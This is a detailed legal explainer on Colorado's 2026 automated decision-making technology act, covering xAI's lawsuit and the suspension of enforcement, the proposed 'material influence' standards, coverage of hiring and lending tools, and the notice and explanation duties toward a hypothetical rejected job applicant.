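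The Denver hotel chain can therefore expect the same protection as xAI, but less securely, because it is not a party. Federal procedure lets a nonparty enforce an order that grants it relief, but Colorado might argue that this order only paused a lawsuit and benefited other businesses by accident. Judge Chung applied a test for pausing cases, which considers factors such as cost and convenience, and did not assess who was likely to win. Magistrate judges generally cannot decide contested requests for injunctions unless all parties consent, and not all of them had. The order is secure mainly because the attorney general agreed to it.

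The suspension of enforcement applies to the 2026 Act because it covers "any legislation replacing or amending" the 2024 law, if enacted "during this legislative session". This wording is unlikely to exclude the Act just because Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session's 120 days ran out. The motion, as quoted by StateScoop (2026), refers to legislation enacted during the "2026 Regular Session", which is the ordinary way to describe a bill that both houses passed before adjourning. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) also reports that enforcement of the 2026 Act is suspended.

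The order does not cover House Bill 26-1263, the chatbot law that starts on the same day, because that law does not replace the 2024 Act. The order also does not suspend the 2026 Act, so the hotel chain will have a legal duty to notify applicants starting January 1.

### When enforcement could begin

The motion and the order give different end points for the pause in enforcement, and mixing them up probably causes some of the confusion. In the motion, which Proskauer quotes, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce either law until he had finished making the rules. On that statement alone, enforcement could start the day after he adopted them. The order lasts longer, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI must make within 28 days of the rules' final adoption.

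If the attorney general adopted the rules on December 15, the case might proceed as follows. The response and reply dates assume the Denver court's usual deadlines, and the date of the ruling is a guess:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | The attorney general adopts final rules |
| January 12, 2027 | Last day for xAI's motion |
| February 2 | Colorado's response is due |
| February 16 | xAI's reply is due |
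| March 15 | The court rules |
| March 29 | Last day on which violations are protected |

On this timetable, the attorney general could not act on violations from the first three months of the year. If he finished the rules later, or the judge took until summer, that period would be longer. The order does not define "final adoption", so the parties could disagree about whether the 28 days start when he adopts the rules or when the state publishes them.

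Under the order, whether the attorney general could pursue a violation depends on when it occurred, not when the state discovers it. If the hotel chain failed to notify an applicant on March 20, he could not pursue that failure at any time while the order stood, but he could pursue one from March 30. The order would also bind his successor, because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity.

The protection for other businesses ends 14 days after the ruling, even if xAI wins. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need, and xAI has asked for one that protects only itself. A victory for xAI could therefore protect the hotel chain's supplier without protecting the hotel chain. The attorney general could still try to enforce the law against other businesses, though he might hesitate after a judge had found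 it probably unconstitutional.

The Justice Department could ask the court to stop Colorado from enforcing the law against anyone, because the Civil Rights Act entitles it to the same relief as if it had brought the case itself. But it would need an equal protection argument, and the 2026 Act provides very little basis for one.

xAI could also withdraw its lawsuit. A plaintiff can normally do so without permission until the defendant answers, which Colorado has not done. The suspension would then probably lapse, unless the Justice Department kept the case going. If xAI simply missed its deadline, there would be no ruling to start the 14 days, and the attorney general would have to ask the court to lift the order.

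On November 16, 2026, the docket showed no injunction motion and no amended complaint. The only entries since April concerned one lawyer's withdrawal from the case in October.

### Would xAI get its injunction?

To win a preliminary injunction, xAI must show that it will probably win the case and that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest. xAI has already failed twice against other states.

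xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal court refused an injunction in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, and xAI appealed. The California case resembles the disclosure claim in the Colorado case, but a California ruling does not bind a court in Denver.

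In July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of intimate body parts not shown in the original picture. The judge denied an injunction on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the denial mainly to xAI's delay, because the company waited almost three months after the law passed and then asked for emergency relief three days before it took effect. The judge also found no irreparable harm. xAI appealed this decision too.

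Colorado has only a weak argument about delay, since it agreed to the timetable, but it can argue that the 2026 Act would do xAI little harm. xAI warned in its complaint that retraining Grok would require a significant investment. The 2026 Act does not require retraining, and the cost of writing a few documents is a much smaller injury. An injunction against the whole Act therefore looks unlikely, though xAI might persuade a judge to block a particular disclosure duty or the Act's application to people outside Colorado.

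### What Washington can do without Congress

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. In it, he singled out Colorado's law, which he said might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws by March 11, 2026. Cooper and colleagues note that the list had not appeared by late April.

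The order did not change Colorado law. The Constitution places federal statutes and treaties above state law, but an executive order is an instruction from the president to his officials. It can override state law only where Congress or the Constitution has given him that power, and Congress has not given him general authority over state AI laws. Like xAI, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

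Squire Patton Boggs calls the Colorado intervention the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. The intervention is probably linked to the order, but this is not certain. Cooper and colleagues point out that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, and its complaint does not address the law's effect on interstate trade, which the president had named as a ground for suing.

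In the order, the administration also threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with laws it opposed. According to xAI's complaint, Weiser said he would sue if Colorado lost funding over the 2024 Act. He would have a reasonable case, because Congress controls spending and the president cannot freely add conditions of his own. But the threat can work even if withholding the funds would fail in court, because a state may drop its law to avoid the dispute.

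The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement in mid-2026 as part of the same campaign. As the executive order had asked, the commission developed the legal theory that a state forces companies to deceive their customers if it makes them alter a model's truthful output. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that the proposal specifically mentions Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already voted to repeal.

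In a policy statement, an agency explains how it understands a law and intends to use it. The statement lacks the force of a regulation, and judges can reject its reasoning. A company could cite it when fighting a state penalty, but would still have to prove that it could not obey both the state and federal laws, or that the state law obstructed the federal one. That would be difficult under the 2026 Act. If the hotel chain tells an applicant that a program scored her application and explains how the score affected the result, it does not change the score or deceive anyone.

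### What Congress could do

Only Congress could override state AI laws without a court challenge to each one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws from a budget bill, and later attempts to block them had also failed by April 2026. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for uniform national rules, warning that a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws would hold back American AI. The framework has no legal effect of its own.

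In June 2024, Colorado leaders Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez jointly said they hoped the state's law would show Congress that states wanted a national framework. But they disagree with the administration about whether a state should have to wait for one.

Any pending bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the 2026 Act begins, and its supporters would have to introduce it again. A ban limited to state laws that regulate AI specifically would probably remove Colorado's notices and explanations. The general discrimination statutes would stay in place unless Congress went further, so an applicant like Derek Mobley could still sue over a biased program, but he would be less likely to know that a program had rejected him.

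## Which systems and decisions does the 2026 law cover?

The 2026 Act covers software that uses personal data to compute something about a person, such as a score or a ranking, when that output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about the person's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or public benefits. Businesses and nonprofits of every size have to comply, but the Act exempts many insurers and health-care providers from most of its duties. The attorney general's draft rules would define "trivial" so loosely that the Act would not cover some influential tools. No final rules had appeared by early December 2026.

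### Is the software ADMT?

The 2026 law defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so it also includes fixed-rule software, most of which the 2024 Act left out. For example, a short script that rejects any job applicant with a career break of more than a year would count as ADMT.

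The 2026 law excludes 14 technologies, including calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. The 2024 Act's exclusions did not apply to technologies that contributed to a consequential decision. The 2026 law has no such exception, so a vendor might try to avoid it by calling a scoring product a "database". A judge would probably reject that argument, because a product that scores people does more than store records.

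It also excludes tools that a business uses only to prepare material for a person to read, for example by summarizing, translating or sorting it. Many products that summarize applications also rate them, and a tool used for both would not qualify for this exclusion.

The definition excludes a general chatbot if no one has contracted for, advertised, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in one. A chatbot that meets the first condition is still not excluded if its terms do not address such decisions.

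### Is the decision consequential?

The 2026 law covers only decisions in seven areas, including education and public benefits, which it calls "covered domains". Legal services, which the 2024 Act included, are not among them.

Some of the domains are narrower than their names imply. Employment means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a program that decides which independent contractors can drive for a delivery app is probably outside the Act. Housing means leasing or buying residential property in Colorado. In its August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law defined a financial or lending service as credit, installment plans, money transfers, check cashing, and deposit or checking accounts. The definition does not list brokerage accounts.

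Under the Act, a deployer is a "person doing business in Colorado", but the Act does not specify whether that includes a state agency that decides who gets public benefits such as food assistance. Lawmakers were presumably thinking of agencies when they listed government services, but an agency could dispute that it is a deployer.

Within a domain, a decision counts if it concerns a person's access, eligibility, selection or compensation, or the provision of the service. A decision about price or terms counts only if it is likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access, or fundamentally change it in some other way. A decision that raises a borrower's loan cost by $3 a month would probably not count.

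The Act also lists activities that are not consequential decisions:

- routine matters such as scheduling, customer service triage and adapting lessons to a pupil, if they do not materially influence access, selection, pay or price
- advertising, marketing, search, content moderation and product recommendations
- narrow procedural tasks that produce no prediction or inference about a person
- summaries for human review, if they contain no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the result
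- fraud prevention, cybersecurity, sanctions compliance and controls against money laundering

Under the new law, a lender that uses AI to choose who sees a loan advertisement does not have to notify anyone, a question the 2024 Act left open. The lender could still violate older discrimination laws. The exclusion for product recommendations may cause more disputes. If a bank's software steers some customers toward a more expensive loan, the bank can call that a recommendation, but a customer who never saw the cheaper loan could reasonably argue that it was a decision about her terms.

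### Does the output materially influence the result?

An output materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one large enough to matter. The Act lists ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying as ways of affecting an outcome, and it excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

This test comes from the working group's proposal of March 2026. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes it as a higher bar than the 2024 Act's "substantial factor" test. The new wording requires that the output affect the outcome, not just that it could. The hotel manager who agrees with the program's score 95 times out of 100 could therefore argue that in most cases she would have made the same decision without it.

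The attorney general could reasonably reply that any score a manager uses has already affected the result, because the Act lists "scoring" among the ways to affect an outcome. The statute supports both readings, so businesses and consumer groups have fought over the rules.

A business has to notify people before it uses covered ADMT, when it does not yet know whether the score will affect the decision. So the hotel chain would be wise to notify every applicant whose file goes through the program.

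### The attorney general's rules

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on what businesses must tell people after an adverse outcome and how people can correct their data or get a human review. The Act specifically allows, but does not require, rules on "materially influence", and it mentions "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators".

| Date in 2026 | Step |
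|---|---|
| June 15 to July 13 | The department publishes questions and collects informal comments |
| August 11 | It files draft rules and opens the formal comment period |
| September 4 | Deadline for comments that could shape a revised draft |
| October 6 | The department releases an interim draft, two weeks after the date it had planned |
| October 26 | It holds a public hearing, the last scheduled day for comments |

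The opening dates come from the Colorado Attorney General's web page for the informal comments, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). The August draft did not define material influence. The Colorado Department of Law offered two possible standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to choose. The employment law firm Ogletree calls Standard 1 the lower threshold, which means more tools would fall under the Act.

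| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor is de minimis if | its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | it is not a "substantial factor" |
| If other factors mattered more | the output can still count | the output may be de minimis if they mattered significantly more |
| Evidence that helps a business | the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it | the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supports the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

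Under both versions, the attorney general would presume material influence if an output such as a score, ranking or recommendation is about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen information, and it agrees with the final decision. The business could then try to prove that the output was de minimis.

An example shows how far apart the standards are. Suppose the hotel chain gives each finalist for one job up to 80 points for an interview and up to 20 from its program:

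| | Interview (out of 80) | Program (out of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| Beth | 62 | 10 | 72 |

Ana gets the job, although Beth did better in the interview. Under Standard 1 the Act clearly applies, because a fifth of the available points is not trivial and the program's points changed the result. Under Standard 2 the chain could argue that the program was a minor factor because the interview counted for four times as much. The attorney general could reply that Beth would have won on the interview alone, so the other information does not support rejecting her, and he would probably win this case. But if Beth had also scored slightly lower than Ana in the interview, the chain would have a strong defense, even if the program's low score had already made the interviewer doubt her.

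Crenshaw's comments for the US Chamber of Commerce show that the department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft. That draft also lets a business rebut the presumption with evidence that it consistently applies a hard cut-off. The August notice gave a minimum grade average as an example. The cut-off must be separate from the program's output, so the hotel chain could not use its pass mark of 70 as a defense, because it applies that mark to the program's score to decide who gets an interview.

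Standard 2 is hard to reconcile with the statute. In ordinary legal usage, a factor can be insubstantial without being de minimis, and the legislature put the word "trivial" right next to the test. Standard 2 also brings back "substantial factor", a phrase lawmakers had just removed after two years of complaints, and the August text does not define it. Businesses won the narrower standard but may find it harder to predict how it will be applied.

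### The argument over the presumption

Crenshaw welcomed the choice of Standard 2 but wants the department to delete the part of the presumption that depends on whether the decision matches the output. He argues that a trained reviewer and a good program will often reach the same conclusion independently, so the rule treats correlation as causation and "penalizes accuracy". He also thinks it would discourage companies from having people review the results, since the review would not benefit them when the reviewer agrees with the output. He would apply the Act only if the decision-maker lacked authority or knowledge, or did not independently review other relevant information. He also wants to exclude tools that only apply criteria people set in advance.

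Other trade groups want similar changes. The technology association NetChoice asked the department to require "substantial, actual reliance" on the output. CCIA (2026), which also represents technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's, which covers only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's association, argued that software does not materially influence a decision if it only sorts out cases for a person to review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, filed before the interim draft, that the rules could cover ordinary business activity.

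Consumer groups consider the drafts too weak. In July, EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the department to close loopholes in the statute. After the interim draft, they called the proposed rules a positive step but objected that some provisions could let deployers evade responsibility. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams made the same argument at the October hearing.

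The practical argument for reading the law broadly is that each business decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. If the hotel chain concludes that its score was de minimis, it sends no notice, and the rejected applicant never learns that there was a score to contest. The applicant cannot check the manager's reasoning, and the manager may not know how much the score influenced the decision, but the chain at least has its own records.

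Crenshaw is right that agreement between a person and a program does not prove influence. But a rebuttable presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and it makes sense to ask the party that has it. The legislature also explicitly allowed the attorney general to use presumptions, which weakens the claim that this one conflicts with the statute. His worry about discouraging human review would be stronger if the evidence were hard to collect, but a manager can easily write down her own view before she opens the program's ranking. Standard 2 does not require that order, so a manager could look at the ranking first and still claim an independent review.

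Tools that apply fixed criteria are harder to classify. The August draft gives the example of an organization that refuses a homebuyer a grant because software found her income was above the $75,000 limit, and it treats the software as covered ADMT. Crenshaw can fairly ask what the software added, since the organization set the limit. But software can misread a bank statement, and a notice would give the applicant a chance to find the mistake.

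### Five tools

The table applies the test to five tools, assuming that no special exemption applies.

| Tool | ADMT? | Consequential decision? | Material influence? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé ranker | Yes | Yes | Presumed | Almost always |
| Meeting summarizer used in hiring | No, if it only summarizes | – | – | No |
| General chatbot that compares candidates | Probably | Yes | Presumed if the manager follows it | Probably |
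| Rent-deposit score | Yes | Yes, if the cost limits access | Yes, if it sets the amount | Usually |
| Fraud check | Yes | No | – | No |

Suppose a program ranks 87 job applicants and a hotel manager reads only the top ten files. In an almost identical example in the August draft, the employer owes notices to the 77 people it did not select. The manager cannot claim that she independently judged applications she never opened. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers to expect the Act to cover any tool that ranks or scores people. The Act may apply even when people check the program's recommendation. In another of the draft's examples, two people review a program's promotion recommendation, and the employer still owes the rejected employee a notice.

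The deployer is less clear if a staffing agency runs the program and sends the hotel chain its top ten applicants. The department asked the public about this arrangement in August. Its draft defines "deploy" as making use of covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a consequential decision, which could describe both businesses. Until final rules settle the question, the two businesses should agree in writing on who will notify applicants.

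A meeting summarizer that records a job interview and condenses it to one page is outside the Act. If the tool adds that the candidate is a "strong fit", it is no longer only summarizing but making a recommendation. Even a remark that she "seemed nervous" might take the tool outside the exclusion, because both proposed standards count any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference. An employer that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has reason to turn such features off. The exclusion has a drawback for applicants, though, because a neutral summary can also lose someone the job if it omits her best answer.

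Suppose the manager pastes three résumés into a general chatbot and asks which candidate is best, even though the chatbot's terms prohibit using it for hiring decisions. The hotel chain might claim the chatbot exclusion, but that applies only if no "person" intended the chatbot for use in a consequential decision, and the manager did intend that. The chain could reply that "person" refers to the chatbot's maker. A judge would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would let an employer benefit from breaking the terms of use.

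If the exclusion does not apply and the manager follows the chatbot's advice, the chain has used covered ADMT, possibly without anyone at headquarters knowing, and should have told the applicants beforehand. The chatbot's maker probably would not have to give the chain documentation, because a developer has disclosure duties only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for such decisions.

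In one example from the August draft, a landlord's program gives a prospective tenant 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, and the landlord asks for a deposit of two months' rent instead of the usual one. The draft treats the higher deposit as an adverse outcome. In another example, a tenant has to pay $2,500 for an apartment when other tenants paid as little as $1,500 for one of the same size. The Act covers terms only when they are likely to limit a tenant's access to the apartment, so the landlord could still argue that the higher deposit did not. That argument might work for an extra $50, but it would be weak for an extra month's rent, which many people could not raise before moving day.

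The 2026 law does not treat fraud prevention as a consequential decision. If a bank's program flags a loan application because the name and Social Security number do not match, and the bank refuses it, the law does not require the bank to notify the applicant, even if she is honest and the program is wrong. The 2024 Act's exemption did not cover fraud tools that use facial recognition. The new exclusion for fraud prevention has no such limit, although the separate one for sanctions compliance does. If the bank also used the fraud score to set interest rates, the 2026 law would apply because the bank would be pricing loans.

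### Insurers, health care, lenders and schools

An insurer subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms and predictive models automatically complies with the 2026 Act in its insurance business. But if it uses a program to hire claims adjusters, it has the same duties as any other employer. An insurer not subject to that law has to explain adverse outcomes to its customers.

The Act lists health care as a covered domain but exempts most of the organizations that provide it. Hospitals, doctors' practices and health plans covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from nearly all of the Act's duties, as are their contractors when working for them. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. More specific duties still apply to decisions about employment and about whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance, such as discounted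 care. The exemption in the 2024 Act was much narrower, covering only some AI recommendations.

A health-care provider gets the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. An out-of-state telehealth company with Colorado patients may therefore have more duties than a Denver hospital. The clinic in xAI's complaint, which treats a traveling Colorado resident, would not be a deployer if it does no business in Colorado, so the Act would not cover it.

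The Act also exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, such as software that looks for tumors in scans, and drug and device research under the agency's oversight. The section on liability for discrimination still applies to the medical devices and to HIPAA bodies.

Lenders get no such exemption, and banks and credit unions have lost the one that the 2024 Act gave some of them. The only relief lenders get under the 2026 Act is that when federal credit law requires them to explain a refusal, the same letter can serve as the Colorado notice if it contains everything Colorado requires. The August draft would accept the federal explanation of the decision, plus details of how to get information about the program and exercise the new rights. Some decisions need no federal notice. In one of the draft's examples, a bank that uses a program to decide which overdue credit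 card accounts to send to collections has to write a Colorado notice for each customer affected.

Schools subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, can use their existing channels for notices, corrections and appeals, but they still have to provide the information the law requires. The August draft describes a student who wanted a full scholarship but received half her tuition, $16,850, after a program assessed her. The school has to give her the reasons but can send them the way it sends other FERPA notices. A private high school not subject to FERPA would have to follow the general rules.

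### No exemption for small businesses

The signed text of the 2026 Act has no exemption for small businesses. Some summaries mention one, but they may be describing the 2024 Act, which had one for small deployers. Zweifel-Keegan confirms that Colorado's new duties apply to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. A landlord with two employees who uses a tenant-scoring service has to send the same notices as a national chain. Size could still affect one duty, because the August draft lists a deployer's "size and capacity" among the factors for deciding whether a human review is commercially reasonable.

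## What must companies do, and what can a rejected applicant ask for?

From January 1, 2027, software companies must document their decision tools for the businesses that use them. Those businesses must give notice before they use such a tool on someone and explain any adverse outcome within 30 days. A rejected applicant can then ask for the data behind the decision, correction of factual mistakes, and review by a person who can overturn the result. She cannot demand a different score, and a business can refuse a human review that is not "commercially reasonable".

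The statute is brief on most of these points, so the attorney general's rules matter a great deal. The Colorado Department of Law's first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), is dated August 11, and an interim draft followed in October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, reports that the attorney general adopted a revised text on November 19 but that it was not yet final in early December. If November 19 counts as "final adoption" under the April court order, xAI has until December 17 to ask for its injunction. Companies must comply from January 1 even though the order suspends enforcement.

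### Elena's application

Suppose Elena, who lives in Denver, applies for a front-desk job at the hotel chain on January 5, 2027. The software company's program gives her 61 points, below the pass mark of 70, so the chain rejects her on January 15 without anyone reading her application.

The program marked Elena down for a long career break, but it got the length wrong. She left her last job in March 2026, ten months earlier. The program recorded March 2025 and counted 22 months.

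| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The software company's documentation must be available to the chain |
| January 5 | Elena applies, and the chain must have posted its notice |
| January 15 | The chain rejects her |
| February 14 | Last day for the chain's explanation |
| February 16 | Elena asks for information, a correction and a human review |
| February 26 | Last day for the chain to confirm her request for a review |
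| March 3 | Last day for information about the program |
| April 2 | Last day to act on the correction and finish the review |
| January 15, 2030 | The chain's three-year duty to keep records of the decision ends |

The statute sets the February 14 and 2030 dates, and the rules set the deadlines between them. The Act covers decisions made on or after January 1, so the chain would owe Elena the same explanation even if she had applied in December.

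Her case clearly falls under the Act, because the score alone ended her application. Staney reports that if a manager had also read the file, the adopted rules would still presume that the score influenced the decision, as long as the manager saw the score before or during the process. The October draft applied this presumption only if the result matched the score. Crenshaw (2026) criticized that condition, and it has apparently been dropped, so the presumption now covers more decisions, although he wanted it to cover fewer.

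### What the software company owes the hotel chain

Under the text passed by the Colorado General Assembly, a developer must make five things available to each deployer, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data that trained it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
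- instructions for using it, monitoring it and, where relevant, reviewing its results
- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs in order to write its own notices and explanations

The software company owes the chain all of this because it sells its program for hiring.

The August draft made the list more specific. The company would have to name the types of decision the program is and isn't meant for, and tell the chain whether the training data included sensitive or biometric information. The draft recommended, but did not require, instructions for working out which factors produced a particular score. The chain will need those instructions most, because it has to explain Elena's rejection to her.

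The word "known" limits how much the chain can learn. The 2024 Act would have made the software company describe how it had tested for discrimination. The 2026 Act drops that duty, so a company that has never compared men's scores with women's has no known gap to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) lists testing among the subjects of the proposed rules for developers, but the August rules themselves did not require test results. The hotel chain can still ask for test results in its contract, and would be wise to.

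A developer may keep trade secrets out of its documentation, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds something the deployer needs for its notices. Under the August draft, it would also have to cite its legal authority for withholding the information and provide enough other detail to meet the statute. The software company could therefore keep secret exactly how many points an applicant loses for a career break, but it could hardly hide that career breaks lower the score, because the chain needs to know that to explain its rejections.

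If a company's product contains another developer's covered tool and customers configure the product further, the August draft would require the company to get the other developer's documentation and pass it on. The draft's example is a business application built on a general language model. But the maker of a general model may have no such documentation, because it owes none unless it offered the model for consequential decisions.

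A developer also has to tell its customers about any update likely to materially affect the tool's output or intended use, but not about cosmetic changes or minor bug fixes. It can do this through published release notes if it tells each customer directly that they are available. The statute requires this only "within a reasonable time". If the software company changed how the program treats career breaks on January 8 and told the chain on January 25, the chain would have rejected Elena without knowing that the program had changed. A judge might still consider the 17-day delay reasonable.

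### A notice that Elena may never have read

Before the program influences the decision, the hotel chain must give Elena a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it uses such technology and tell her how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough if applicants can reasonably find it where they deal with the chain, for example through a link beside the application's submit button.

A notice posted only on the chain's careers page would probably be too far from the transaction if Elena applied through an outside job site and never saw that page. The August draft would also require the chain to post the notice in every language it normally uses to inform applicants, and in a form that people with disabilities can use.

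Applicants may not open even a well-placed link, and the chain does not have to check whether they do. A separate email to every applicant would cost more and might also go unread. The greater weakness is that the notice need not explain what the program is for, as the 2024 Act would have required, or what it looks for. Elena could read the whole notice without learning that a career break would count against her, so she would have no reason to explain hers in the application. The Act also gives her no right to refuse the scoring and ask for a person instead.

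Businesses complain instead that they may also have to give overlapping notices under the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general law on personal data. FPF (2026), the think tank that analyzed the 2024 law, asked the department to clarify how a company can meet both laws' transparency duties and to streamline the rights they give consumers. One combined notice would be cheaper, but applicants might miss the sentence about the hiring program in a long privacy policy.

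### The explanation due by February 14

The chain has 30 days after the decision to send Elena three things: a plain-language description of the decision and the program's role in it, a simple way to request more information, and an explanation of her rights. The deadline, February 14, is a Sunday, so a careful employer would send them by Friday the 12th. Under the August draft, the employer met the deadline if it sent them on time, even if a letter arrived later. The draft also called for delivery by two methods, such as email and post, if the employer had both available, and for printed letters to use at least 12-point type.

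The statute does not explicitly require the chain to give its reasons. The August draft added that duty, and it is the most important thing the draft added for applicants. The chain would have to state the principal reasons for the rejection specifically, and the draft rejected any explanation that only refers to "internal standards or policies". Three more requirements apply to a case like Elena's:

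- If a reason was an inference about her, the chain must identify the inference and the personal data behind it.
- If a reason was a score, the chain must tell her the score and the data behind it.
- If any of her data led to automatic rejection under the chain's standards, the chain must tell her so.

The chain must also describe what any human reviewers did. An explanation that met all of this might read:

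> We have decided not to interview you for the front-desk job. An automated system scored your application 61 out of 100, and we automatically reject applications that score below 70. No employee reviewed yours. Your score was low mainly because the system predicted that you would leave within a year, based on the 22 months since your last job.

Elena would spot the mistake at once, but the chain could probably satisfy the August draft with a less detailed explanation. The draft accepts as specific enough a statement that the decision was based on the applicant's "credit score and length of employment". In another of its examples, an employer attributes an inference to the person's employment history and location. If the chain told Elena only that the prediction came from her employment history, she would know what kind of data counted against her but not that the program had misread it.

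Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, raised this problem in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed two days before the October hearing. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision, because people can contest a decision only if they can identify its grounds and investigate what may be wrong. The final rules could achieve this fairly easily by requiring companies to disclose the value the program used, here 22 months, as well as the category.

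#### When the employer does not understand its own tool

Some employers cannot tell which factors produced a score. Under the August draft, a deployer would violate the disclosure duty if it could not explain how the tool influenced the decision, how it used the person's data, or what the principal reasons were. Fisher Phillips warns employers that ignorance will not excuse them, and Ogletree Deakins (2026) suggests making sure they understand their tools before the law takes effect.

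The hotel chain has to supply the program's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of data only to the extent that the software company has given it the necessary information. But it must describe the decision and the program's role in every case. If the software company refuses to explain the scores, the chain cannot use that refusal as a reason to withhold the description from Elena, and may have to stop using the program.

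The chain may also withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells Elena that it has withheld something. She has no practical way to check whether what it withheld is a trade secret. Under the August draft, the software company would have to give the chain a useful substitute for any secret it withheld, but the chain would not have to give Elena one. The draft does not settle whether a company can withhold the principal reason for a decision by calling it a trade secret. The better reading is that a company can protect the formula but not the reason, since otherwise any vendor could defeat the disclosure duty by labeling its factors confidential.

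#### A federal notice can replace the reasons

Applicants may get a weaker explanation if the program uses a background check or credit report. Federal law already requires an employer to send a notice when it rejects someone because of such a report. The August draft would let the employer adapt this notice for Colorado, as lenders can with their refusal letters.

That works well for loans, because a lender has to give reasons in its letter. The federal notice to job applicants identifies the company that supplied the report and explains how to dispute it, but the employer does not have to say why it rejected the applicant. If the hotel chain's program had used a background check, Elena might never have learned that the career break mattered. The statute allows this substitution only for creditors, so the draft's version for employers is hard to justify.

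Business groups mainly worried about having too little time to comply. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, pointed out that even adding a Colorado page to an existing federal notice means drafting it, building it into computer systems, coordinating with other companies and training staff. It warned that businesses might have two months or less once the requirements were settled. The rules were adopted on November 19, which leaves them about six weeks. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups at the October hearing also cited possible conflicts with existing laws.

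### Asking what the program used

On February 16 Elena follows the link in the explanation and first asks for general information about the program: its name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the data it used. The August draft required the chain to provide this immediately online or by phone, and within ten business days if she asked by email. The adopted rules set the limit at 15 days, according to Staney, which moves the deadline for an emailed request from March 2 to March 3. The August draft did not let the chain demand proof of her identity for this information, which is the same for everyone.

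The sources of the data have been more disputed. In August the department wanted deployers to name each source, including specific data brokers, courts, schools and former employers. If a broker had obtained a record from a court, the deployer would have to name both. The October draft went further by presuming that a deployer knows where its vendors get their information. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with many suppliers. He also noted that the statute asks for "types, categories, and sources" of data, wording he thinks would make little sense if every source had to be named. SIFMA proposed letting companies list categories when they cannot trace each source.

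Elena has a good reason to want the sources named. If the wrong date came from a data broker, other employers may be using it too, and she cannot ask the broker to fix it if she knows only that the hotel chain used "employment records". The statute's wording also supports her, because "sources" would add little if it only meant more categories. The industry's argument is stronger for suppliers several steps away, whose dealings a hotel chain cannot see. Crenshaw's fallback of naming the direct supplier would be practical, but Elena might then have to trace the original source herself.

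#### Her own data, including the score

Elena can also ask for the personal data the chain used in her case. The statute grants this indirectly, by entitling her to "instructions for requesting personal data". The August draft turned this into a right to every specific piece, including all the inputs about her, her final score or rank, and any predictions. The chain would have to explain internal codes in terms an ordinary person could understand.

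The October draft kept the score on this list. Crenshaw wants it removed, arguing that scores often come from proprietary models and that someone could use the scores to work out a model's logic or commit fraud. He would give people the categories of data that went into a score but not the score.

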